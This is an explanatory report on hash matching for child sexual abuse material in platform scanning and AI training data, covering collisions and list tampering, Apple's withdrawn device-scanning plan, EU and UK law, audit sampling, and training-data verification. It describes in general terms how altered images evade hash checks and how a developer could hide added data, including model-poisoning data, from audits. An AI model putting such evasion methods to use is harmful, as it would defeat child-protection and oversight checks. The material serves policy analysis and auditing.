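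Secret hash functions can also leak, as both NeuralHash and PhotoDNA did. In March 2026, CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some newly demonstrated attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA in use. Replacing PhotoDNA would take a long time because so many hash lists depend on it.

Ofcom points out that secrecy also has a drawback, because public scrutiny could help reduce accidental errors. Publishing a function does not make it secure, however. *DINOHash* (Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, 2025) presents an open-source function trained to resist attack, but when Sun and colleagues knew the design, they evaded its undefended version every time.

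Outsiders usually can't submit a picture to a developer's training-data scan and immediately see whether it matched, which gives the developer an advantage over an online platform. The developer can lose this advantage by publishing exactly which images a scan removed, or by running a removal service that instantly confirms each match. Keeping the matching threshold private and delaying confirmations would make probing harder, but the scan should still work reasonably well even if someone learns how it operates.

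### Who would attack a training set

Copies of pictures online usually differ from the originals because of cropping, resizing and recompression, not because someone was trying to evade an AI developer's filters. Copies missed because of these ordinary changes are therefore the more immediate problem. But a developer can also scrape images that were altered to evade someone else's checks. Someone who alters an abuse image to get it past a platform's PhotoDNA check has also hidden it from a developer who scrapes that platform and runs PhotoDNA. Similarly, a reposted artwork that was altered to escape copyright monitoring could remain in the training data after the artist asks for its removal.

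An attacker could also publish many altered copies of a passage or picture, hoping that deduplication would miss them and a model would learn the content. Altered copies of text do add to memorisation, but the attacker would have to choose the alterations without knowing which tools future developers will use.

Others might want legitimate data removed. Prokos and colleagues give the example of an attacker who triggers matches on harmless but politically charged content to stifle speech. The person who posted the content on a platform can appeal, but nobody may notice when a developer drops an image from a training set. Removing it would usually have a tiny effect on a model trained on a billion images, but it could matter for a small dataset or a rare subject.

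Attacks on the hash list are more powerful because one bad entry affects everyone who uses the list. Ofcom describes three ways to corrupt it: deleting entries, adding images that don't belong, and adding an image that does belong but that someone has altered so its hash matches a harmless image's. Adding an image that doesn't belong requires no technical skill, only influence over the people who maintain the list. Ofcom's example is an allegation, reported by the BBC, that OnlyFans conspired to blacklist rivals.

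Removal requests have a similar weakness, because a false claimant doesn't need to engineer a collision and can submit the picture they want removed. The developer can guard against this by checking the claimant's right to the image, having a person compare the matches before deletion, and keeping enough information to reverse a mistake.

There is much less evidence of real attacks than evidence that attacks are possible. Ofcom wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated these exploits in the laboratory, but there was little evidence on how well they would scale in real systems. Microsoft has confirmed that some would work on a deployed function, but this does not show that offenders have used them or that altered images have entered a training set.

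The scans of LAION-5B and NudeNet do not show how common disguised images are, because none was designed to count altered copies that hash matching had missed. An organization legally allowed to hold the material could estimate the number of such copies by running a different kind of matcher on images that PhotoDNA did not flag, then checking by eye which ones were copies of images on the hash list. It would still be hard to tell whether a copy had been altered to avoid detection or had escaped a match because of an ordinary crop.

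## The dispute over scanning on users' devices

Client-side scanning means checking content on a user's own device, usually before an app encrypts and sends it. Apple planned such a system in 2021, using NeuralHash, but later abandoned it. The argument since then has been about private photos and messages rather than training data, but it concerns the same hash functions and secret lists.

Scanning on users' devices is a response to end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. If a company's servers can't read a photo, they can't hash it, so the matching has to start on the user's device.

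### Apple's plan

The plan covered photos that people were uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. It had five steps.

1. Apple would collect hashes of known CSAM and keep only those that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied. Educated Guesswork, a blog by Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, quotes this rule from an Apple document.
2. Apple would scramble, or "blind", the hashes with a secret key and put the result on every iPhone, where the owner could not read it.
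3. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, use the blinded list to encode whether it matched, and attach an encrypted package called a safety voucher. According to Apple, the voucher also held the hash and a "visual derivative" of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy. The phone's owner would not learn whether the photo had matched.
4. Apple would be unable to read any of an account's vouchers until about 30 photos had matched.
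5. Apple would then check the matching photos' visual derivatives with a second hash function, and its staff would look at them. If they found CSAM, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

A technique called threshold secret sharing would enforce the limit of 30. The phone would generate a secret key for the account and encode it in a curve. If the limit were two, the curve would be a straight line, and the key would be the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each matching photo would give Apple one point on the line. One point would reveal nothing about the key, because infinitely many lines pass through any point. With two points, Apple could work out the line and therefore the key. For a limit of 30, the curve would be a polynomial of degree 29, and Apple would need 30 points to find it.

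According to *Crypto in Context*, a paper on the social side of cryptography, few people questioned the soundness of Apple's security proofs, but critics objected to the system itself.

### One account in a trillion

Apple said the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. This figure applies to accounts that pass the threshold, so the error rate for single photos could be much higher.

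*Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold* quotes an Apple document on how the company set the threshold. Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million images that were not CSAM and found three false matches. It found none in a separate collection of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest real one.

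If errors on different photos are independent, the chance that an account reaches 30 false matches is

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ²⁹/29!),

where λ is the number of photos multiplied by the error rate per photo. At one error in a million, this chance stays below one in a trillion until the library holds about 5.8 million photos. For most people's libraries it would be far smaller still, so Apple's claim follows from its assumptions with plenty of room to spare.

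The threshold also means that Apple would never notice someone with 29 photos that matched the list. Apple would likewise miss anyone who turned off iCloud Photos.

### The withdrawal

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021. Researchers soon engineered collisions for NeuralHash. By 4 September, Apple had agreed to postpone the launch, as *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* records. In December 2022, Apple abandoned the plan and announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos.

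Apple explained its reasons in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for the company to detect CSAM. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored data would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Both had been central arguments of Apple's critics.

In a 2023 open letter, academics stated that Apple withdrew its scanning system after less than two weeks because of privacy concerns and because people had already hijacked and manipulated it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that, without a citation, this was "complete speculation about Apple's motives". The timing was wrong, since Apple took about four weeks to postpone the plan and 16 months to drop it. The privacy explanation matches the one Apple later gave.

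### The case for checking on the device

Child-protection organisations emphasise the harm that continues while images circulate. In *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online*, the IWF says that victims can be revictimised each time someone shares an image again, and that some material circulates for decades. It accepts that offenders may move to other services but argues that every barrier reduces circulation. It also points out that similar technology already detects malware and blocks harmful websites.

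NCMEC supported Apple's plan and said privacy and child protection could coexist. It has estimated that widespread end-to-end encryption would eliminate more than half of its CyberTipline reports, because companies could no longer see the images they now report.

Farid argued in 2019 that encryption need not have this effect, because a phone can compute a photo's hash before encrypting it. Farid noted that WhatsApp already checked messages for suspicious links on users' devices.

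The IWF also favours "upload prevention" for encrypted services and presents it in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* as a way to stop the spread of abuse images while protecting privacy. An app checks a picture against a hash list before encrypting it and blocks the upload if the picture matches. Unlike Apple's plan, such a system need not report anyone or send a copy of the picture to a reviewer.

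Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at Britain's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agencies, made the most detailed technical case for client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Writing in a personal capacity, they found no reason why it could not be safe in many situations. They argued for judging particular designs against particular kinds of abuse, rather than scanning in general, because detecting known images and detecting grooming require different tools and carry different risks.

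### The case against

Fourteen security researchers, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They looked for a design that would give the police substantial benefits without undue risk to law-abiding people, and found none. They wrote that Apple had used some of the best talent in the field and still not produced a secure, trustworthy and effective system.

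"Bugs in Our Pockets" objects to comparing client-side scanning with malware detection, because antivirus software works for the device's owner and client-side scanning works against them. The paper calls client-side scanning bulk interception spread across many devices and argues that the law should treat it like wiretapping. Such scanning can also go further than a wiretap by searching stored files that the owner has never sent to anyone.

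They also expect the scanning to spread to other content. Once phones can block abuse images, a court could order that they also block intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners could sue to have their material blocked too. Extending the search from pictures to text or speech would take only a software update.

Finally, Abelson and colleagues warn that scanning software gives hostile states, criminals or a user's partner something new to exploit. The academics' 2023 letter made a stronger claim, likening client-side scanning to spyware that gives adversaries easy access to a device. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection rejects this comparison, saying there is no technical connection between the two and noting that Apple already scans for sensitive photos on devices. The Centre is right that matching a hash doesn't by itself let an intruder in. Abelson and colleagues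 claim only that most devices have vulnerabilities, so an intruder could misuse a scanner that is already there.

Scientists have continued to object in open letters. The latest, from December 2026, is the fifth since 2023 and had more than 650 signatories within days, according to *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (Alvy, 2026). The signatories warn that undemocratic governments could use such a system to detect memes that criticise them, and that it would inhibit ordinary users, especially teenagers. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes the letter's description of perceptual hashing as "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed".

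### Can safeguards make up for a weak hash?

Apple planned to use the threshold, the second hash function and human reviewers to catch NeuralHash's mistakes. Critics who show that NeuralHash makes errors have therefore not shown that Apple would have accused innocent people.

But the threshold's protection depends heavily on the error rate per photo. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 false matches among unblurred faces, or about one in 1.7 billion comparisons. At that rate, checking photos against a hypothetical list of a million similar portraits would produce about one false match in every 1,700 photos, nearly 600 times the rate in Apple's worst case. The table applies the formula above to a library of only such portraits.

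| Portraits in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of reaching 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.8 | about 1 in 700 billion |
| 20,000 | 11.7 | about 1 in 180,000 |
| 40,000 | 23.4 | about 1 in 9 |

This case is deliberately extreme, because real photo libraries and hash lists contain much besides frontal portraits. Apple's test on 100 million images is better evidence for ordinary users. Even so, doubling the number of portraits makes an account about four million times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Doubling the error rate would have the same effect, so Apple's figure is only as reliable as its estimate of that rate. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a family album may contain dozens of similar photos of one child, which could all falsely match together.

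The second hash function should stop most of these mistakes, and a reviewer should stop nearly all the rest. Educated Guesswork adds that if attackers learned how the second function worked, Apple could replace it without changing the software on users' phones. The remaining harm would be to privacy, because Apple's staff would look at a stranger's family photos before finding them innocent.

Upload prevention can't use Apple's main safeguard of waiting for 30 matches, because an app has to decide about each picture as the user sends it. At Apple's measured rate of three errors in 100 million, a service carrying a billion pictures a day would wrongly block about 30 of them. At one error in a million, it would wrongly block 1,000. These rates are easier to accept because blocking a harmless picture is much less serious than reporting its owner.

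The argument about errors at scale is strongest against searches for new material. Alvy calculates that a system with a 1% error rate would raise a million false alarms for every 100 million harmless items. That is a reasonable warning about classifiers that look for unknown images or grooming. But 1% is far too high an estimate for strict matching against known images, where Apple's test produced three errors in 100 million items. An earlier letter, from September 2025, draws this distinction. In the passages quoted in Patrick Breyer's *'Danger to Democracy'*, it says that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown CSAM without making many errors.

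None of Apple's safeguards would have found a copy that NeuralHash missed. Offenders could also avoid the system, so it would mainly have caught people who didn't know about it or were careless.

### Can anyone prove what is on a list?

A phone's owner can't inspect a blinded list, and publishing the list unblinded would help offenders find out which images it covers. Apple therefore promised to publish a fingerprint of the whole blinded list, so that people could check that their phone had the same list as everyone else's. This would make it hard to target one person with a special list, but people couldn't use the fingerprint to learn which images are on the list.

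The rule that two organisations must supply each hash offers more protection, since a single government could not add a picture by putting pressure on one organisation. Two governments that cooperated still could. The rule also shortens the list. When LAION cleaned its dataset, the IWF's hashes matched 18 links and C3P's matched 1,129, so a rule that required both organisations to agree would have removed at most 18. (LAION used exact hashes. Perceptual hashes would probably overlap more, because two different copies of a picture can share one.)

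Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, then at Princeton University, proposed stronger checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023). They designed three cryptographic protocols that work with systems like Apple's.

- Outside groups can certify that they approved the set of hashes, and users can verify that their device uses that set.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not in the set, without revealing what is in it.
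- Users eventually receive notice if the system wrongly matched their content.

With the second protocol, a newspaper could ask for proof that a well-known protest photograph was not on the list. The operator could not fake the proof without breaking the cryptography. This is better than a promise, but it only covers pictures that someone thinks to ask about, so a government could still add an obscure leaflet it wanted to trace.

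Certification also requires users to trust the certifying groups, because the protocol proves that those groups approved the list, but not that they judged each image correctly or resisted pressure. Notification reaches users only after a mistake and does nothing about images the system missed.

Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully resolve whether users can trust the list or the software. Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a similar matching system before Apple announced its own, and warned publicly in 2021 that such technology was dangerous because governments could repurpose it. Their later protocols reduce what users have to take on faith but do not remove that risk.

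### Can a scan keep to one purpose?

Apple said in 2021 that it would refuse any government demand to add other kinds of content to the list. Abelson and colleagues reply that only policy prevents this, and policies can change. Cryptography can show who approved a list, but it can't stop a parliament from requiring a different one by law.

Hash matching on servers began with CSAM and now also covers terrorist content and intimate images of adults. Companies and charities announced these extensions openly, and many people would welcome them. The extensions show that the purpose of scanning can grow, as the critics predict, but they are not evidence of secret political censorship.

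In the EU's negotiations over message scanning, at least nine member states want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Others would allow searches only for images, and some only for known images. Each addition still serves child protection but requires a less accurate kind of detection. Someone who accepted scanning because hash matching makes few mistakes could end up with a system that mostly uses classifiers.

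### Where EU law stands

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered webmail and messaging apps. Companies that want to scan messages for CSAM therefore need an exemption. A temporary exemption adopted in 2021 let them scan voluntarily.

That exemption expired on 3 April 2026, leaving a gap of more than three months. Talks on extending it had deadlocked on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Two days before the exemption expired, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that companies would lose the legal clarity that let them detect and report abuse.

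On 9 July the European Parliament amended a replacement put forward by the Council, which represents the member states (Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026)). The Council accepted the changes later that month. It said that accepting them did not bind it in the negotiations on a permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028.

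The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover a message that is still on the sender's phone, waiting to be encrypted, so messaging services cannot use the derogation for client-side scanning.

For other messages, the regulation requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them, but it doesn't require this for matches to known material. Companies must also publish the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology they use. Their first reports are due in early 2027, six months after the regulation took effect.

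These reports could fill a large gap in the evidence, although the regulation doesn't specify whether companies should calculate error rates as a share of items scanned or of items flagged. The European Commission could specify this in the standard reporting form it has to design. The 2021 law also called for error rates, but Microsoft did not supply one.

The permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, is unfinished. Its original version could have required companies to scan encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council adopted a negotiating position without an explicit duty to scan all private messages (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*). Parliament wants searches to target specific users, with a judge's approval, and to cover only known material.

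Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. But a proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, leaked on 1 December 2026 and would remove this explicit protection. The German Bar Association says this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The IWF has urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary exemption continues to apply.

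### Where UK law stands

British law leaves more room for scanning encrypted services. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private as well as public communications, or to make its best efforts to develop or obtain such technology. The Act has no exception for end-to-end encryption.

Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain an expert's report and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet minimum standards of accuracy approved by the government. While Parliament was considering the bill in September 2023, a minister said that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. The two sides disagree about whether it is feasible, so the assurance left the dispute unresolved.

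The Act does not allow Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice to recommend automated scanning of private communications, so the hash-matching rules that Ofcom extended in November 2026 do not apply to private messages.

In June 2026 the IWF backed a government move to make technology companies detect and block nudity on children's devices. This requires a classifier and can protect a child without sending a report to anyone. But it would still make content scanning a normal part of a phone, which worries Abelson and colleagues.

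### What carries over to training data

Like an iPhone owner, an AI developer who uses a CSAM hash list cannot see what the entries depict. The protocols of Scheffler and colleagues could help here too. An archive of news photographs, for example, could ask for proof that a list would not remove its pictures from training sets. This would be easier than on phones, because the list's keeper would deal with a few companies instead of hundreds of millions of devices.

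Apple also published more about its expected errors than most AI developers have, including the size of its test, the number of false matches, the rate it assumed and the threshold. Amazon disclosed neither the hash function nor the threshold that produced its million false matches.

Developers can expand the purpose of filters on training data with even less notice. A developer who has built a filter to remove CSAM can also use it to remove copyrighted pictures or images that a government dislikes, without telling anyone.

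The privacy objections to scanning users' devices mostly do not apply to scanning training images from the public web. That scanning does not search anyone's phone or break the confidentiality of a message, and the EU's rules on message scanning do not govern it. The objections become relevant if a developer wants to train on customers' private photos or chats.

The developer also holds the data, so it doesn't need blinded lists on phones, safety vouchers or a threshold of 30. It can delete a picture after a single match. Apple had to design its system so that the company would see as little as possible, whereas a developer who keeps good records can measure far more of its own errors without intruding on anyone.

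## Making a scan checkable by an outsider

A developer that says it "scanned the data for CSAM" may have searched thoroughly with a well-tested tool or quickly compared the data with a small, outdated hash list. Outsiders can tell which only if the developer records how it ran the scan and lets someone test the result. Soon after Stanford's findings on LAION-5B, Gupta called for a standard process for assembling web-scale datasets, with verifiable checks for harmful material, in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (2024). The main rules and pledges on training data still rely on developers' descriptions of their filtering, without error rates.

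### What to record

An outsider needs eight records, and earlier scans and tests show why each one matters.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hash function, version and image preparation | Resizing images to a fixed size lowered SSCD's precision from 0.93 to 0.84 in the Harvard project's test |
| Threshold | PhotoDNA made 1 false match on unblurred faces at a distance of 150 and 32 at 175 |
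| Issuer, date and size of the hash list | The IWF's list matched 18 links in LAION-5B and C3P's matched 1,129 |
| Items scanned and items skipped | About 30% of the LAION-5B links that Thiel checked were dead |
| Flags raised by each tool | Google counted its hash matches separately, which gave a rejection rate of 1.14% for 2023 |
| Outcomes of human review | Reviewers confirmed 4,376 of Amazon's 1,098,047 flags |
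| Items removed | People with old copies of LAION-5B can clean them by comparing them with the new list |
| Rescans when lists grow | A larger selection of IWF hashes raised LAION's matches from 11 to 18 |

Items that a scan skips are easy to overlook. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual review of the industry's child-safety commitments (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), describes two exemptions from Meta's filtering. Meta does not filter datasets that people have fully reviewed, or datasets from platforms when it has evidence that they use industry-standard measures against CSAM. It judges a platform partly by its terms of service and public statements. The second exemption saves work, but the platform's tools also miss altered copies and novel images. An outsider would need to know how many images entered the training set this way.

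Online platforms also do not typically disclose how many images each type of technology detected, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. Without separate counts, a total that combines hash matches and classifier flags is hard to interpret.

Amazon told the Senate that it had retracted its 1,093,671 false reports, but it left out the technical details another developer would need to judge whether to expect the same precision.

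The developer should keep some of these records private, including the threshold and any list of removals that could help people find abuse images. It can give the full record to an auditor and publish the totals.

### Two sampling checks

An auditor can estimate how many copies a scan misses by planting harmless ones. The auditor chooses ordinary photographs that are not in the training set, adds their fingerprints to a test version of the hash list and makes altered copies, such as cropped or recompressed versions. They then mix 300 of these copies into the raw data, without telling the scan's operators which ones they are, and count how many the scan removes.

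Suppose it removes all 300. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect result is

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰.

If a tool misses 1% of such copies, its chance of finding all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The chance is even smaller at higher miss rates, so a perfect score puts the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the scan missed one copy, this upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The formula does not depend on the size of the training set, so 300 planted copies are as informative in a billion images as in a million. But the limit applies only to the mixture of alterations that the auditor planted. If 100 of the copies were cropped, 100 recompressed and 100 rotated, the limit for cropped copies alone would be about 3%. Finding every planted copy is also weak evidence that the tool would catch alterations designed to evade it.

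To estimate precision, a reviewer examines a random sample of the flags. If the reviewer confirms a share *p* of *n* flags, the usual 95% interval for the precision of the whole scan is

*p* ± 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

If a reviewer confirms 360 of 400 flags, *p* is 0.9 and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. The sample must be random, because a reviewer who sees only the closest matches will overestimate precision.

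This formula works poorly when almost all the flags are right or almost all are wrong. An exact binomial calculation is safer in those cases. For example, a random sample of 400 flags from Amazon's scan would have contained one or two correct ones on average. If it contained two, the exact interval for the share of correct flags would be about 0.06% to 1.8%. Reviewing 400 flags at ten seconds each takes just over an hour, so Amazon could have learned that about 98% or more of its flags were false before it reported any of them.

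Neither check shows how much banned material remains in the data. The planted copies test whether the tool finds images on its list, and the reviewed flags test whether its matches are correct, but both can miss an abuse image that is on no list. Sampling the unflagged images helps little because abuse images are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in a million was abusive, reviewers would have to look at about 3 million images and find none. That would take more than 8,000 hours, and a training set of 5 billion images could still contain nearly 5,000 abuse images.

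The two checks also cannot show that the developer trained its model on the data it had scanned.

### Testing without holding the images

The most direct test would be to run the scanning software on real abuse images and count the ones it misses. Most auditors may not lawfully hold these images, which limits their ability to run this test and to review the images the software flags.

A hotline, such as the IWF or the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), could do the matching. C3P recommends that people who distribute or use training datasets consider working with organisations that can verify images. Its check of NudeNet shows that this is practical for a set of 700,000 images. For a larger or confidential set, the developer could send hashes and hand over an image only when its hash matched.

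The hotline's scan will add little if it uses the same hash function, threshold and list as the developer's, because it will miss the same copies. A different function could find copies that the first one missed, and a newer list could find images that analysts have confirmed since the first scan.

Another solution is a sealed test set. A body that may lawfully hold abuse images would keep a collection of them, along with altered copies, and run the developer's software on it. The developer would receive only the error rates. OpenAI's use of controlled NCMEC data to evaluate its classifier shows that such cooperation is possible. Unlike planted holiday photographs, a sealed set would measure the miss rate on real material. But a developer that could repeat the test many times could tune its settings to that particular collection, so the body would have to limit attempts or replace some of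 the images.

### Legal protection for testers

Governments could also change the law so that approved testers don't risk prosecution. The United Kingdom has gone furthest toward this. Its Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, and some parts took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The Act contains a "technology testing defence". The minister responsible explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) that regulations could give authorised testers a defence to specified offences committed during a test, including those involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

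The government has presented the defence mainly as a way to find out whether AI models can generate abuse images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes tests before a model's release and reports that some campaigners want more. Hanson's letter refers more broadly to testing "technologies", which might include scanning software. The power lets ministers permit tests but does not oblige a developer to test its training data or publish error rates.

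The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate abuse images. According to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the testing defence can cover approved organisations that need to possess such a model. The official text, the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), still listed the offence as "prospective" in August, meaning it was not yet in force. The offence itself includes defences for the intelligence agencies, Ofcom and anyone who acts to prevent or detect crime. A private auditor might be able to use the crime-prevention defence but would have to prove it in court, so advance authorisation would be much safer.

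American proposals would protect developers more than outside auditors. Two senators introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in July 2025. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, one year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in datasets that developers or data collectors scrape from the web. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) said the bill aims to encourage developers to screen their datasets for known CSAM.

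Courts would have to dismiss lawsuits over detection, removal or reporting that followed the framework, except in cases such as intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence. This protection would cover AI developers and companies that specialise in collecting or preparing training data, but apparently not an independent auditor who does none of this work.

The bill does not require error rates, though NIST could include them in the framework. If NIST leaves them out, a developer might gain legal protection for a scan that followed every step but missed many altered copies. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

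Other American proposals focus on what models produce. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a recommendation from Stanford researchers that companies should be able to test rigorously whether their models can produce such material without risking prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" and proposes standards to make reports to NCMEC more useful. A safe harbour for model tests would address a real obstacle, since Meta told Thorn that federal law limits how far it can test its models. But a model that produces no abuse images in a test may still have been trained on some.

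### What developers must disclose

EU law requires messaging services that use its temporary exemption to publish their false positive ratios, but the EU's disclosure rules for training data require much less.

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training content. Those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to include a "general description of measures taken" to avoid or remove illegal content, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Companies need not disclose details of their internal practices.

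A developer could apparently satisfy this section by writing that it compared its images with a CSAM hash list. The template doesn't require the name of the hash function, the threshold, the number of flags or an error rate. It calls removal measures "advisable" when the data is likely to contain illegal material, so the template itself doesn't require filtering.

The size information is also too vague for an outsider to estimate errors. The largest category for images is "more than 1 billion", which covers both a set of 1.1 billion and one of 11 billion. With the same tool and hash list, the larger set would produce ten times as many false matches.

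The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether particular content went into the training data. A company therefore risks a fine for a missing or misleading description, but not simply because its scan missed many copies.

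The update rules have a similar gap. A company must revise its summary after training a model on additional data, at six-month intervals or sooner if the change is significant, but it doesn't have to revise it when a hash list gains new entries, even if they match images already in the training set. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" and companies may disclose more, so a developer could already add its scan records and test results.

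The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds a documentation form for companies that choose to sign up. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains that the form separates information for regulators from information for businesses that build on the model. Companies complete it for each version and keep it available for ten years. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* says the organisation helped secure a requirement that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. Thorn describes a duty to explain the method but does not mention measuring errors. A regulator who receives the explanation may still be able to ask better questions than someone who sees only the public summary.

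The industry's 2024 commitments are even less demanding. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, report confirmed material to the authorities and share their progress regularly. The pledge does not require them to disclose error rates. Companies may give Thorn figures such as the percentage of datasets they have "audited" and the number of abuse images they have found, but Thorn does not verify these figures.

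Some of the resulting figures are misleading without an explanation. Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other images that sexually exploit children. According to a footnote in Portnoff and Simpson's review, this refers to Mistral's filter for nudity and other explicit content. They point out that some exploitative images of children contain no nudity, and that CSAM can have features that other nude images lack. Mistral did not disclose how well its classifiers performed.

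Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, also reported auditing 100% of its datasets and finding no CSAM. This is believable because the studios supply the footage and people review every item. If a company reported zero for a large web crawl, a weak scan would be a more likely explanation than a clean dataset.

Other companies published even less that an outsider could check. Google said it had found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing datasets in 2025 and had reported them. Anthropic said it was still setting up hash matching for its training data. Thorn listed the filtering of "multiple training datasets" among the year's achievements but gave no error rates.

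The Commission could make its template much more useful by requiring three more numbers: how many items the developer scanned, how many planted copies it missed and what share of a random sample of flags its reviewers confirmed. None of these would reveal a trade secret or help anyone find an abuse image.

### Proving which data a model saw

A developer could scan one dataset and then train on another, by mistake or on purpose. Several research groups are working on ways to prove which data a model was trained on. Gupta suggested in 2024 that such proofs might let auditors verify that a model's training data did not include known CSAM.

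Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed one of the first practical methods. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then runs three kinds of check.

1. A model briefly becomes better at predicting the data it has just seen. The auditor measures this effect for an item *d* as the model's average error on data it has not trained on, minus its error on *d*. The result should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*.
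2. The developer must derive the model's random starting values and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. Changing even one item would produce a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the checkpoints.
3. The auditor repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

When the auditor samples 1% of the data, the first two checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, the methods detected several kinds of false record, including one that joined two separate training runs.

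But Choi and colleagues designed the method to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data. They acknowledge that any check that uses much less computation than full retraining is nearly certain to miss a change to a few items. The first check cannot find undeclared data because the auditor does not have the items to test. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal such data, but a developer who added a modest amount to only a few stretches could avoid detection. This is a serious limitation for detecting CSAM, since known abuse images made up a tiny fraction of LAION-5B.

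*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that is much better at detecting additions. The software fingerprints each batch of training data and the model before and after each update, and stores these fingerprints in a chain of signed records. It also reruns a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, this made training at most 19% slower and raised memory use by at most 11%.

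The chance of catching a dishonest developer depends on how many updates are false. If rerunning a false update always exposes it, the chance that *k* false updates all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ. This is 99% for one update, 90% for ten and 5% for 300. A developer who hid a small amount of data in a single update would therefore probably not be caught. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when there is enough hidden data to poison a model, meaning to deliberately change its behaviour.

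Their system also relies on the developer not being able to tamper with the recording software. If the developer releases the finished model but keeps the training data private, the system can expose undeclared data, but it can't expose a false claim to have withheld a particular item, such as a claim to have removed CSAM.

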